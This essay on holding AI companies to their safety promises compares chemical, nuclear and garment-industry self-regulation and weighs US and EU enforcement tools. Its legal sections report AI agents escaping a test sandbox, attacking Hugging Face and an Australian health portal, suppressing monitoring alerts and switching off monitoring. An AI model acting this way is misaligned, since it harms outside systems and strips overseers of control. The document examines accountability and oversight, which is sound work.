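A fixed format is still useful because it makes other checks possible. Every plant answers the same questions every year, so the EPA can find a plant that copies last year's figures. AI companies mostly decide for themselves which results to put in a system card and how to present them. If a company replaces a test between two models, readers can't tell whether the second model is safer or the new test is easier.

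Independent measurement is easier for AI in one respect, because anyone with access to a released model can test it, much as a monitor outside a factory can sample the air. But outsiders can't test a model that a company uses only internally, or see whether the company left out a bad result. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, write that most outside assessments still rely on public information and products. When companies do give deeper access, they usually negotiate a separate contract with each assessor and can strongly influence what assessors examine, when they examine it and what they publish.

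AI also has no public register of the safety tests companies have begun, like the one for clinical trials, so outsiders often learn that a test took place only when the company publishes the result. A register could list the model, the type of test and the expected completion date, but leave out prompts and other details that might help an attacker.

A law's coverage matters as much as its deadlines. British universities could leave the results of most of their trials unposted because the American law didn't apply to those trials, and a plant just below the 25,000-pound threshold can release its chemicals without reporting them. The White House commitments have similar gaps for internal deployment and for models like GPT-4.1.

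Drug companies posted their results before they faced fines, but they needed the FDA's approval to sell their drugs. AI companies generally don't need a regulator's approval to release a model, so they have less reason to comply without a penalty. The penalty should also cover false or careless reports. The EPA's fines were for failing to file. A similar fine might have persuaded xAI to publish Grok 4's model card on the day of release, but it would have no effect on a company that filed on time and reported the results of a weak test.

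## When have companies held one another to a common safety standard?

Companies sometimes police one another, usually after a disaster has damaged their whole industry. American electricity companies began inspecting one another's nuclear plants after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. The American chemical industry wrote its own safety code after gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Clothing brands signed a contract on factory safety after a building collapsed in Bangladesh in 2013. The chemical code did little or nothing to reduce pollution. The nuclear and clothing schemes had stronger penalties and probably achieved more, although their effects are harder to test.

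### Why one company fears another's accident

Customers, investors and regulators often can't tell a careful company from a careless one, so they punish both. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008) cites research showing that when one drug company recalled a product, the shares of 50 rivals fell 1%. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company that recalled them.

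Barnett and King then studied accidents in the American chemical industry. One company's accident did more harm to other companies after a major crisis, and less after the industry adopted its code. The code therefore seems to have protected its members, though not necessarily the people living near their plants. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that a trade association can defend its members' reputation by changing what the public believes, whether or not the plants become any cleaner.

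### Responsible Care

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, adopted the Responsible Care code in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. The code contained more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. For example, members had to keep reducing their waste but could decide by how much, and could arguably comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. One board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the code, but had never done so when King and Lenox wrote.

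King and Lenox compared members with non-members from 1987 to 1996, using reports from 3,606 plants to the Toxics Release Inventory. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit, and scored each plant on the difference:

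relative emissions = actual emissions − predicted emissions

Companies with higher relative emissions were more likely to be members. Between 1990 and 1996, members did not improve faster than non-members. They improved more slowly in the simpler comparisons, but the difference was not statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company with its own past. Toxicity-weighted emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the whole period, so a member could truthfully advertise a large reduction that the code had not caused.

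Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, criticized both comparisons. The simpler one didn't account for the possibility that companies joined because they were struggling to cut pollution. The other relied on the few companies that joined or left during the period. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger instead looked for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were studying, such as regulatory pressure on another plant with the same owner. In their final estimate, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%.

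The same two researchers found a better result for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. A second method gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. One possible reason for the contrast with pollution is that an explosion damages the company's own plant and makes the news, while steady emissions may do neither.

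### What outside certification added

To add an outside check to self-assessment, the association announced compulsory certification in 2002 and launched it in 2005 (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013, *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*). Every member had to complete audits of its headquarters and a sample of its plants by the end of 2007, and renew its certificate every three years.

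*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found that the new audits had no statistically discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on the probability or severity of accidents at 1,136 plants.

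A likely explanation is that the auditors certified management systems. They checked whether a company had a process for setting and pursuing goals, but didn't require any particular level of emissions. An AI auditor who checks only that a company follows its own safety procedures could have as little effect. Certification also had less to add by 2002, because the law then required 75% of the original Responsible Care activities, up from 13% in 1988.

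The American Chemistry Council reports in *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) that it now has outsiders audit nearly 1,200 facilities and that its members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017. Without figures for similar non-members, nobody can tell how much of that cut is due to Responsible Care.

### The nuclear industry's inspectors

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is a nonprofit that American electricity companies founded in 1979. It has 22 members, including every company with a licence to build or run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States. INPO describes its methods in a section of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*:

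1. INPO writes standards with the industry's help, and often sets them above the legal minimum.
2. A team that includes experienced staff from other companies' plants inspects the site. In 1991 this happened about every 17 months.
3. The company receives a written report and an overall numerical rating. It must deal with every weakness in the report, and INPO checks that it has.
4. If the company doesn't respond, INPO's chief executive approaches the company's chief executive and then, if necessary, its board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the company's membership.

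INPO also sends its reports to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer the industry owns collectively, and a bad report raises a member's premiums. Devanney, a blogger scornful of government inspectors, claims that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, can fine a company or order it to shut down a reactor. Joseph Rees, who wrote a detailed study of INPO, called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". If INPO finds that a member has broken federal rules, it must make sure the NRC is told of the violation. King and Lenox report that INPO had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one of those cases.

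Nuclear companies have unusually strong reasons to care about one another's safety. INPO's founding chairman said after Three Mile Island that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee". One reason is public fear. Another is that federal law makes all reactor operators contribute if an accident at one of them causes more damage than its own insurance covers. If 20 companies shared $1 billion of such damage equally, each would pay $50 million, including the 19 that had no accident.

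INPO's record looks good. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that the country hasn't had a nuclear accident since INPO was founded, and the NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, calls INPO's inspections "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". But it's hard to tell how much INPO contributed, because every company joined, leaving no similar non-members for comparison, and because nuclear companies also save money by running safely. Even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million.

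INPO's success could also weaken the regulator it relies on. The NRC cut back one type of inspection in 1982 because INPO was doing similar work. In 2026 Nieh defended plans for fewer plant inspections by pointing to the industry's own safety culture.

### The Bangladesh Accord

On 24 April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them workers making clothes for foreign brands. Within weeks, brands began signing the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh with two international union federations, IndustriALL and UNI Global Union, and several Bangladeshi unions. More than 200 companies eventually joined. The agreement was a five-year contract that the unions could enforce against the brands.

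Each brand paid for the programme according to how much it bought, up to $500,000 a year. Independent engineers inspected about 1,600 factories for fire, electrical and structural hazards. The factory and its workers' representatives were to get the report within two weeks, and the public within six, with a repair plan. Brands had to make sure their suppliers could afford the work, for example by lending them money or paying higher prices. If a factory still refused to make repairs, every signatory had to stop buying from it.

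A committee with equal numbers of union and company representatives, and a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization, ruled on disputes. Either side could appeal to binding arbitration, and a court in the brand's home country could enforce the result. In 2016 the unions brought cases against two brands, accusing them of not doing enough to get their suppliers' factories repaired. Both brands settled. One agreed in January 2018 to pay $2.3 million, of which $2 million went towards repairs at more than 150 factories and the rest to a union fund for workers.

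The engineers found more than 100,000 hazards. By 2018, according to the Accord's own count, factories had fixed about 85% of the hazards found in the first inspections. Some factories might have made repairs without the Accord, since the government and foreign buyers were under pressure to act. But the figure is more informative than a certificate for a management system, because an engineer can see whether a factory has installed a fire door.

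Brands had reason to worry about one another because several often bought from the same factory. A brand that paid for repairs alone would subsidize rivals that bought there more cheaply, and a fire could embarrass all of them.

| | Responsible Care | INPO | Bangladesh Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest penalty | Expulsion, never used by 2000 | Suspension, higher premiums, action by the NRC | Arbitration for brands; loss of customers for factories |
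| What the public could see | The code and, since the reform, who is certified | Industry-wide performance figures | Factory inspection reports and repair plans |
| What stayed private | Self-assessments sent to the association | Plant reports and ratings | Which brand used which factory; names of the brands in arbitration |
| Why members feared others' failures | The public blamed the whole industry | Public fear and shared liability | Shared suppliers and bad publicity |

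### Do poor performers join for cover?

A poor performer can gain more than a good one from a voluntary code that is easy to join. Suppose a clean company expects to lose 10 a year to lawsuits and protests, and a dirty company expects to lose 40. Joining the code costs 8 and halves those losses, because outsiders trust members. The clean company would save only 5, so it stays out. The dirty company would save 20 and come out 12 ahead. Inspections would deter it from joining only if they forced it to spend more than 12 on improvements that brought it no other benefit.

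The evidence that the code sheltered poor performers is stronger than the evidence that it attracted them. King and Lenox's finding that members were dirtier is consistent with companies joining for cover, but doesn't prove that they did. Many of the companies already belonged to the association when it adopted the code, and King and Lenox found no evidence that dirty companies were rushing to join later or that clean ones were leaving. Members also tended to be larger and better known, with more to lose from the industry's bad reputation. They may have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more carefully.

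Demanding standards have the opposite problem, because companies stay out. Of nine companies in a government pilot programme for new reactors, only one had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers by April 2026, according to Camacho. An adviser to one of the others said it was too early to commit to a model designed for larger plants. In Bangladesh, Gap objected to the legal liability in the Accord and joined Walmart and other North American companies in a separate alliance that didn't include unions as parties. These cases show that a strict standard can cover too little of an industry, though not that the companies outside it were less safe.

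### Does secrecy make people more candid?

INPO argues that plant staff speak frankly because they trust it to use what they say privately and constructively. It asks members not to pass its reports outside their own organisations or use them to gain a competitive advantage. INPO's argument is plausible, since an operator who admits to a near miss could otherwise face press coverage or a lawsuit. But INPO has an interest in keeping its reports private, and nobody has tested whether staff at a similar group of plants would say less if the reports were public.

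Secrecy can also leave people outside the industry unaware of safety problems. GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991) reports that over two years the NRC decided about 12 times not to issue a safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry. One of these cases concerned relief valves with faulty settings at three plants. Unlike NRC notices, INPO's warnings aren't public, so people living near other plants may never have learned that the same problem could affect them. GAO recommended that the NRC issue its notices even when INPO had already warned the industry.

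The Bangladesh Accord published its reports, and its engineers still found many hazards. They could inspect a cracked column without anyone's help, whereas INPO's inspectors also need staff to tell them what happens on a night shift when no inspector is there. Confidentiality is therefore probably more useful for interviews than for physical measurements. In an AI company, it might help an assessor find out that staff had felt pressure to approve a model, but there is less reason to keep secret how often the model failed a test.

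Some outsiders who could act on INPO's reports also had access to them. The insurer received copies, and in 1991 the NRC required its inspectors at each plant to read the reports, although they couldn't keep them. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for AI, in which auditors give their full reports to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while the public gets a summarized or redacted version. An AI company that shows its report only to its own board would have INPO's secrecy but not the outside pressure that came from the insurer and the NRC.

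### Which of these conditions hold for AI?

The nearest equivalent for frontier AI companies is the Frontier Model Forum. Its few members can watch one another more easily than the chemical association's roughly 180 members could. But the Forum doesn't include every frontier company. xAI was not among its six members when researchers scored the White House promises.

AI companies have some reason to fear one another's failures. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic's chief executive called for the whole industry to slow down. But a frightened customer can switch from OpenAI to Anthropic, so one company's accident may bring another more business. Electricity companies in 1979 mostly had their own territories and seldom competed for customers, which also made it easier for them to send engineers into one another's plants. An OpenAI engineer inspecting Anthropic could learn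 how to build a better rival product, so AI companies will probably need inspectors who don't work for a competitor.

AI companies could strengthen their shared interest in safety by agreeing to pay part of the damages from one another's accidents, as nuclear reactor operators must. A company that would owe $100 million if a rival's agents caused a disaster would want someone to inspect that rival. It might also insist on seeing the results before agreeing to share the risk. Such an agreement couldn't cover the worst disasters, but it would give companies a financial reason to report a rival's weak safeguards instead of waiting to profit from its failure.

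Members of the Frontier Model Forum also have no common standard that a company could fail to meet. The Forum's guidance on outside assessments describes current and emerging practices "rather than prescribed standards", which the Forum says don't yet exist. It also notes that assessors' results are hard to compare without technical standards. Without waiting for better tests, the companies could agree on a simpler rule, such as the conditional promise to publish a system card on the day of every release.

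The rule would still need a penalty. INPO relies on a regulator that can close a plant, while AI companies generally don't need a licence to release a model. Andrew King, who studied Responsible Care, argues in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes use pressure from nongovernmental organisations or the threat of regulation to discipline members. Competition law often limits how far companies can punish one another for breaking a joint agreement. The Bangladesh Accord let unions bring cases. They didn't compete with the clothing companies, and their members worked in the buildings.

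## Which promises can be enforced, and by whom?

Unions could take clothing brands to arbitration because the brands had signed a contract with them. Most of the AI companies' safety promises aren't contracts, so outsiders usually can't sue a company just for breaking one. But a company can get into legal trouble if it misleads customers or investors about its safety work, and the laws against this cover almost any safety claim. A few governments have also passed frontier AI laws that require companies to write safety rules for themselves and follow them. These laws are narrower, but they make it easier to prove that a company broke a promise.

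### Misleading customers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. To establish deception, it must show that a company's claim or omission was likely to mislead customers acting reasonably, and that it mattered to their decisions. It doesn't have to show intent. The FTC presumes that explicit claims about safety matter to customers. A company might still dispute this for claims about tests on pathogens, which matter little to most business customers.

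Claims about what a company does now are easier to enforce than promises about what it will do later, because a broken promise isn't automatically deceptive. If a company says in January that it will test every model and changes its mind in June, the January statement may have been honest. The FTC has a much easier case if the company was still telling customers in July that it tested every model. This applies even to the White House Accord, which has no legal force of its own. A signatory might break the law by falsely telling customers it has hired an auditor, even though it breaks no law by never hiring one.

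The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception. It can obtain an order requiring the company to stop, and then seek more than $50,000 for each violation of the order. In 2012, for example, it finalised an order against Facebook, which it had accused of breaking privacy promises to users. Facebook agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion for violating that order.

The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that the inquiry concerns possible unfair or deceptive acts and harm to consumers. In October the agency subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on security incidents and safeguards, and for some of their marketing materials, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. The marketing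 materials matter because proving deception means comparing what a company told its customers with its own records. Keith's *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (2026) notes that when the inquiry became public, the FTC had not said whether it had found violations or what action might follow.

States have similar laws, and many can seek fines for a first offence. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026, accusing them of concealing serious risks of ChatGPT while marketing it to the public. The state seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (*Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). After the Hugging Face attack, a coalition of attorneys general wrote to OpenAI saying it might have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's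 Office (*Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

These laws don't depend on new theories about AI. In May 2026 California sued the genetic testing company formerly known as 23andMe over a breach that exposed the data of nearly 7 million users. The state alleges that the company advertised its commitment to security while ignoring numerous warnings that intruders had got into its systems (Bloomberg Government, *California Sues 23andMe Over 2023 Breach of Millions' Data*, 2026). California made much the same argument against OpenAI six months later.

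### California's suit against OpenAI

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026, bringing two claims. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes the case as the first state lawsuit over the cyberattacks by OpenAI's agents.

The first is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public by repeatedly saying that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure, isolated environments. It also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its internal policies and, in the weeks before the attack, ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped.

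To win on this point, California must show that the public was likely to be deceived, but need not show that OpenAI intended to deceive anyone or that a particular customer relied on the claims. It must still identify specific statements. The state can check a claim such as "We test in secure environments" against the facts, but a general statement that OpenAI cares about safety would be much harder to prove false.

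The second claim is that OpenAI's unsafe testing is a public nuisance, a legal term for something that harms a community or a considerable number of people. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state wants the court to weigh the potential harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users against the social value of such tests. This claim doesn't depend on a promise, so California could win it even if OpenAI had never said anything about safety.

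Bonta has asked the court to order safer testing and to make OpenAI give up any profits from the conduct. He also wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The total depends mainly on what counts as a violation. The state says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 such incidents as one violation each by both defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. If it instead counted a misleading statement to each of a million users as a violation by both, they could reach $5 billion. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million for misleading marketing of surgical mesh, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations.

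The 80 incidents are less well established than the attack on Hugging Face. IBTimes UK points out that they are cases OpenAI reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted letters, so nobody outside the company can say how serious most of the incidents were.

OpenAI responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI company has identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). OpenAI also denied stonewalling (Myrow, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, 2026). It said it had briefed Bonta's office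 several times and had found no other incident as severe. The state disagrees, and points to an OpenAI agent that hacked into an Australian government health statistics portal in June.

No court had ruled on either claim by 17 November, and Bonta's newsletter of 22 November announced nothing beyond the filing, according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*. Stanford law professor Daniel Ho told Myrow that a judge could order OpenAI to monitor its agents better, and that the exchange of evidence before trial could reveal more about what happened. The public would probably learn much less if the two sides settled first.

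California also has some power over OpenAI that it lacks over most of the company's rivals. OpenAI began as a charity, and in 2025 it needed approval from the attorneys general of California and Delaware to restructure. WTOP News' *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety* (2025) reported that the two officials wrote to OpenAI that its charitable mission required it to ensure safe deployment, and that they would enforce this. Bonta later signed a binding agreement with OpenAI that included an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which cites Politico. If OpenAI released a model without that review, California could argue that the company had broken an agreement with the state, and wouldn't have to show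 that OpenAI had misled anyone.

### Misleading investors

A company that sells shares to the public takes on a stricter duty to tell the truth. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares in the offering can sue if the registration statement, which the company files beforehand, was false or misleading about something a reasonable investor would have considered important. They don't need to show that the company knew it was false. Section 11 now applies to Anthropic, which sold shares to the public in November.

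Suppose a company falsely states in its registration statement that "we test every model before our staff use it". Investors buy at $100 a share, and the price falls to $80 after a newspaper reveals that the company skipped tests. Buyers who still hold their shares can claim up to $20 a share, or $200 million for 10 million shares. The company can reduce the amount by showing that part of the fall had another cause, such as a general drop in technology shares.

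Statements made outside the registration statement are harder to sue over. The main anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5, requires proof that the company knew its statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. Investors must also show that they relied on the statement and that it caused their loss. The Securities and Exchange Commission can bring its own case without proving reliance or loss. The rule also covers private share sales, so it applies to what OpenAI tells investors even though the company hasn't listed.

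Investors have a weaker case when a company gives an opinion or describes its plans. A statement like "We believe our safeguards are adequate" can be misleading if the company doesn't believe it or leaves out facts that undermine it, such as a warning from its own security team. After a public offering, companies also get some legal protection for predictions that carry meaningful warnings. Anthropic's 93 pages of risks make the company harder to sue, though they may also have been useful to investors.

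Securities law protects people who lose money on shares. If a safety failure harmed thousands of other people but left the share price unchanged, investors would have little to claim.

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, makes a company's safety framework enforceable. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) calls it the first American law to regulate developers of frontier models. Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold.

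Such a company must publish, implement and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe, among other things, the company's approach to setting thresholds for dangerous abilities, using outside assessors, protecting model weights and managing the risks of using a model internally. The company must also publish a report with each new frontier model.

California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation if the company:

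- fails to publish a required document,
- doesn't report a serious incident to the state,
- makes a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its compliance with the framework, or
- departs from the framework.

The last item is the biggest change from ordinary consumer law. If a framework says that staff will run a certain test before using a model, the state needs to prove only that they didn't run it, not that any customer noticed or anything went wrong. The law makes an exception for misleading statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

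The duty to report incidents is weaker. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI did not have to report the attack on Hugging Face, because the duty covers only incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes safety evaluations like the one OpenAI was running. However, the statute also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and it excludes only evaluations designed to bring out that behaviour. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, so the exclusion may not apply. Any reports go to the state's emergency services office, so the public may not see them.

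Even when a company plainly breaks its framework, the state has to find out before it can act. SB 53 doesn't require an outside audit, but it protects staff who work on serious safety risks if they report violations to the authorities. Bonta's office also planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block. These hires should help it interpret internal test records.

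The maximum penalty is small for a frontier company. Anthropic took in $1 million about every two hours in 2025. A company that broke its framework for 50 models could owe more, but the fine for a single missed test is unlikely to change a release date. Bad publicity and legal costs might matter more than the fine.

### New York, Illinois and a different idea in California

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, resembles SB 53 but has higher penalties. Governor Kathy Hochul announced when she signed it in December 2025 that the state's Attorney General would be able to sue large developers for failing to submit reports or making false statements, and seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Companies will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

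Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028, whereas a company can comply with California's SB 53 by explaining how it uses outside assessors. An auditor can look for broken promises that an attorney general has no reason to suspect. Audits matter most for promises about internal testing, because customers and journalists can't observe that testing.

Another California bill, SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have used rewards instead of penalties. Private bodies approved by the state would have certified AI models, and developers of certified models would have gained some protection against lawsuits over injuries or damage. A company might accept a demanding standard in exchange for that protection. But certifying bodies might compete for customers by requiring less, which would give careless companies the same protection as careful ones.

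### The EU AI Act and its Code

The European Commission can impose much larger fines than any American state law on frontier AI allows. Under the AI Act, it can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, 3% of 2025 revenue would be about $138 million. The Commission must prove that the company broke the Act intentionally or negligently. It can also fine a company that gives it misleading information or refuses access to a model, and it can restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the European market. These powers apply from 2 August 2026, but companies have until August 2027 to make models released before 2 August 2025 comply.

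The Code of Practice has legal force only through the Act. A signatory can use the Code to show that it meets the Act's requirements, and the Commission must take the signatory's commitments under the Code into account when setting a fine. But to impose a fine, the Commission must show that the company broke the Act, not just that it departed from the Code.

The EU AI Act requires companies to evaluate models that carry systemic risk, but the requirement to use outside evaluators comes from the Code of Practice, not the Act itself. The Code exempts a company that fails to find outside evaluators only if it started looking early, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days.

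A signatory that tests a new model only with its own staff, and qualifies for no exemption, has broken the Code. But it could argue that its internal tests were thorough enough to satisfy the Act, and the Commission would have to show that they weren't. The Commission could investigate by testing the model itself or appointing independent experts to do so. Many companies will probably follow the Code anyway, because defending a different method to the Commission takes work and could fail.

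### A federal bill

Congress has not passed a comparable law. The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would require the largest developers to publish model cards and plans for managing severe risks, report incidents and submit to independent audits. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July with five cosponsors from both parties. The bill is part of a package, the Great American AI Act, which its authors split so that several committees could consider the parts separately.

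In September the bill was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and said the parts of the package might be combined for a floor vote in December (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). When California sued in mid-November, Reuters still described compulsory audits as a proposal from some legislators.

Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that supports the bill, explains that the government would license competing organisations to verify companies' work and could revoke the licence of any that did poorly. The same standard, adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk, would apply to both companies and verifiers. Fathom also wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix weaknesses early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". If Congress doesn't add them, an auditor might find a serious gap that nobody could order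 the company to close.

That weakness would matter more because the bill would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control, according to the office of Lori Trahan, its Democratic cosponsor. A company would have one set of duties instead of three, but if the federal agency enforced them weakly, a state attorney general might no longer be able to step in.

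### Does enforcement make promises vaguer?

Enforcement can discourage companies from making exact promises. Suppose company A says it will run 200 attack tests on every model before staff use it, then runs 190 on one of them. Company B says it tests its models "appropriately" and runs ten. Under SB 53, California could probably take action against A, even though A ran far more tests, so A's lawyers will advise it to make vaguer promises, as B does.

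Securities law also rewards companies for saying little that is specific. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), investors accused a health insurer of misleading them about its compliance with regulations. A federal appeals court held that the company's statements about its policies and its commitment to integrity were too general for a reasonable investor to rely on. The decision makes sense, since nobody can prove such statements false.

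Some events in AI fit this objection. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause less than eight weeks after SB 53 made safety frameworks binding. But Anthropic gave other reasons for the change, and companies also weaken promises that nobody can enforce. In 2025, for example, before SB 53 took effect, OpenAI added a clause allowing it to relax its safeguards in response to a rival. The timing of Anthropic's decision is therefore weak evidence that the law caused it.

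Being under investigation did not stop OpenAI from making a new promise. On 16 September, after Bonta had opened his inquiry, the company published a framework for disclosing misbehaviour by its models and said that it would lean towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain". It had plenty of reasons to do this after the Hugging Face attack.

Enforcement may discourage companies from disclosing safety failures. According to the Associated Press, Bonta cited OpenAI's own report that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring, as well as the company's count of its losses of control. KQED reported in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed containment failures, and noted that the lack of disclosures from Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and others didn't mean they had had none. A company that discloses less gives prosecutors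 less to cite. This gives some weight to OpenAI's complaint that California has singled it out, although the state would reply that it sued over OpenAI's conduct, not its disclosures.

A legal minimum, which supporters of regulation propose, is a good answer to both problems. If every company must run a specified test and publish how many attacks it tried and how many succeeded, company B can't avoid the duty by writing a vaguer promise. It also can't gain by hiding an incident that the law requires everyone to report, unless it thinks it won't get caught. Companies could still be vague about anything beyond the minimum, and some would do only the minimum.

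SB 53 sets only part of such a minimum. A company must include thresholds in its framework, but it chooses how strict they are. It can also change them later, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law is therefore better at stopping a company from quietly ignoring its rules than at stopping it from weakening them. The European Code has a similar gap, because signatories define acceptable risk for themselves.

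Lawmakers could further reduce the incentive for vagueness by punishing a concealed failure much more heavily than one the company admits. Suppose company A misses ten tests it promised to run, and owes $100,000 if it reports this within a week but $20 million if it hides it and the state finds out. Even if the chance of discovery is only 5%, hiding the failure costs $1 million on average, ten times as much as reporting it. A could then keep its promise exact without much fear of an honest mistake. SB 53 lets a court consider how serious a violation is, but its $1 million maximum penalty is too low to have this effect. In the same example, hiding the missed tests would cost A at most $50,000 on average, less than the $100,000 for reporting them.

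| Promise or claim | Who can enforce it | What they must prove | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety claim to US customers | FTC | It was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to them | Usually an order to stop; over $50,000 for each later violation of the order |
| Safety claim to the public in California | Attorney General | The public was likely to be deceived | Up to $2,500 per violation, court orders, repayment |
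| Claim in a registration statement for shares | People who bought the shares | It was false or misleading and important to investors | Buyers' losses, measured from no more than the offering price |
| Other claims to investors | Securities and Exchange Commission; investors | The company also knew it was false or was reckless; investors must show reliance and loss | Fines or damages |
| Company's own safety framework (SB 53) | California's Attorney General | The company didn't follow it | Up to $1 million per violation |
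| Reports required by the RAISE Act, from 2027 | New York's Attorney General | A report was missing or a statement was false | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| Commitments under the EU Code | European Commission | The company broke the AI Act itself, intentionally or negligently | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| White House and Seoul commitments, and the Accord | Nobody directly | A false claim to have kept them could fall under the laws on misleading people | None for breaking the promise alone |

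## What should be published, and how often?

A legal minimum for safety reports would have to specify what goes into them and when they are due. Companies now usually publish a test's score but leave out some of the details an outsider needs to interpret it. They publish mostly when they release a model, which helps customers but can miss models that only the company's own staff use. A better schedule would add a report at least every three months and another when staff start using a new model.

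### What an outsider needs to know

Suppose a company tests its model on 100 virology questions, announces a score of 20%, and concludes that the model can't help an untrained person make a dangerous virus. To judge that conclusion, an outsider needs to know:

- the exact claim, including what score would have contradicted it,
- which version of the model the company tested, and whether it released the same one,
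- the test method, such as the number of questions and the form of the answers,
- the raw result, rather than a description such as "low",
- the conditions, including which safeguards were on and what tools the model could use,
- any known failures in the test or the safeguards, and
- what the company left out, and why.

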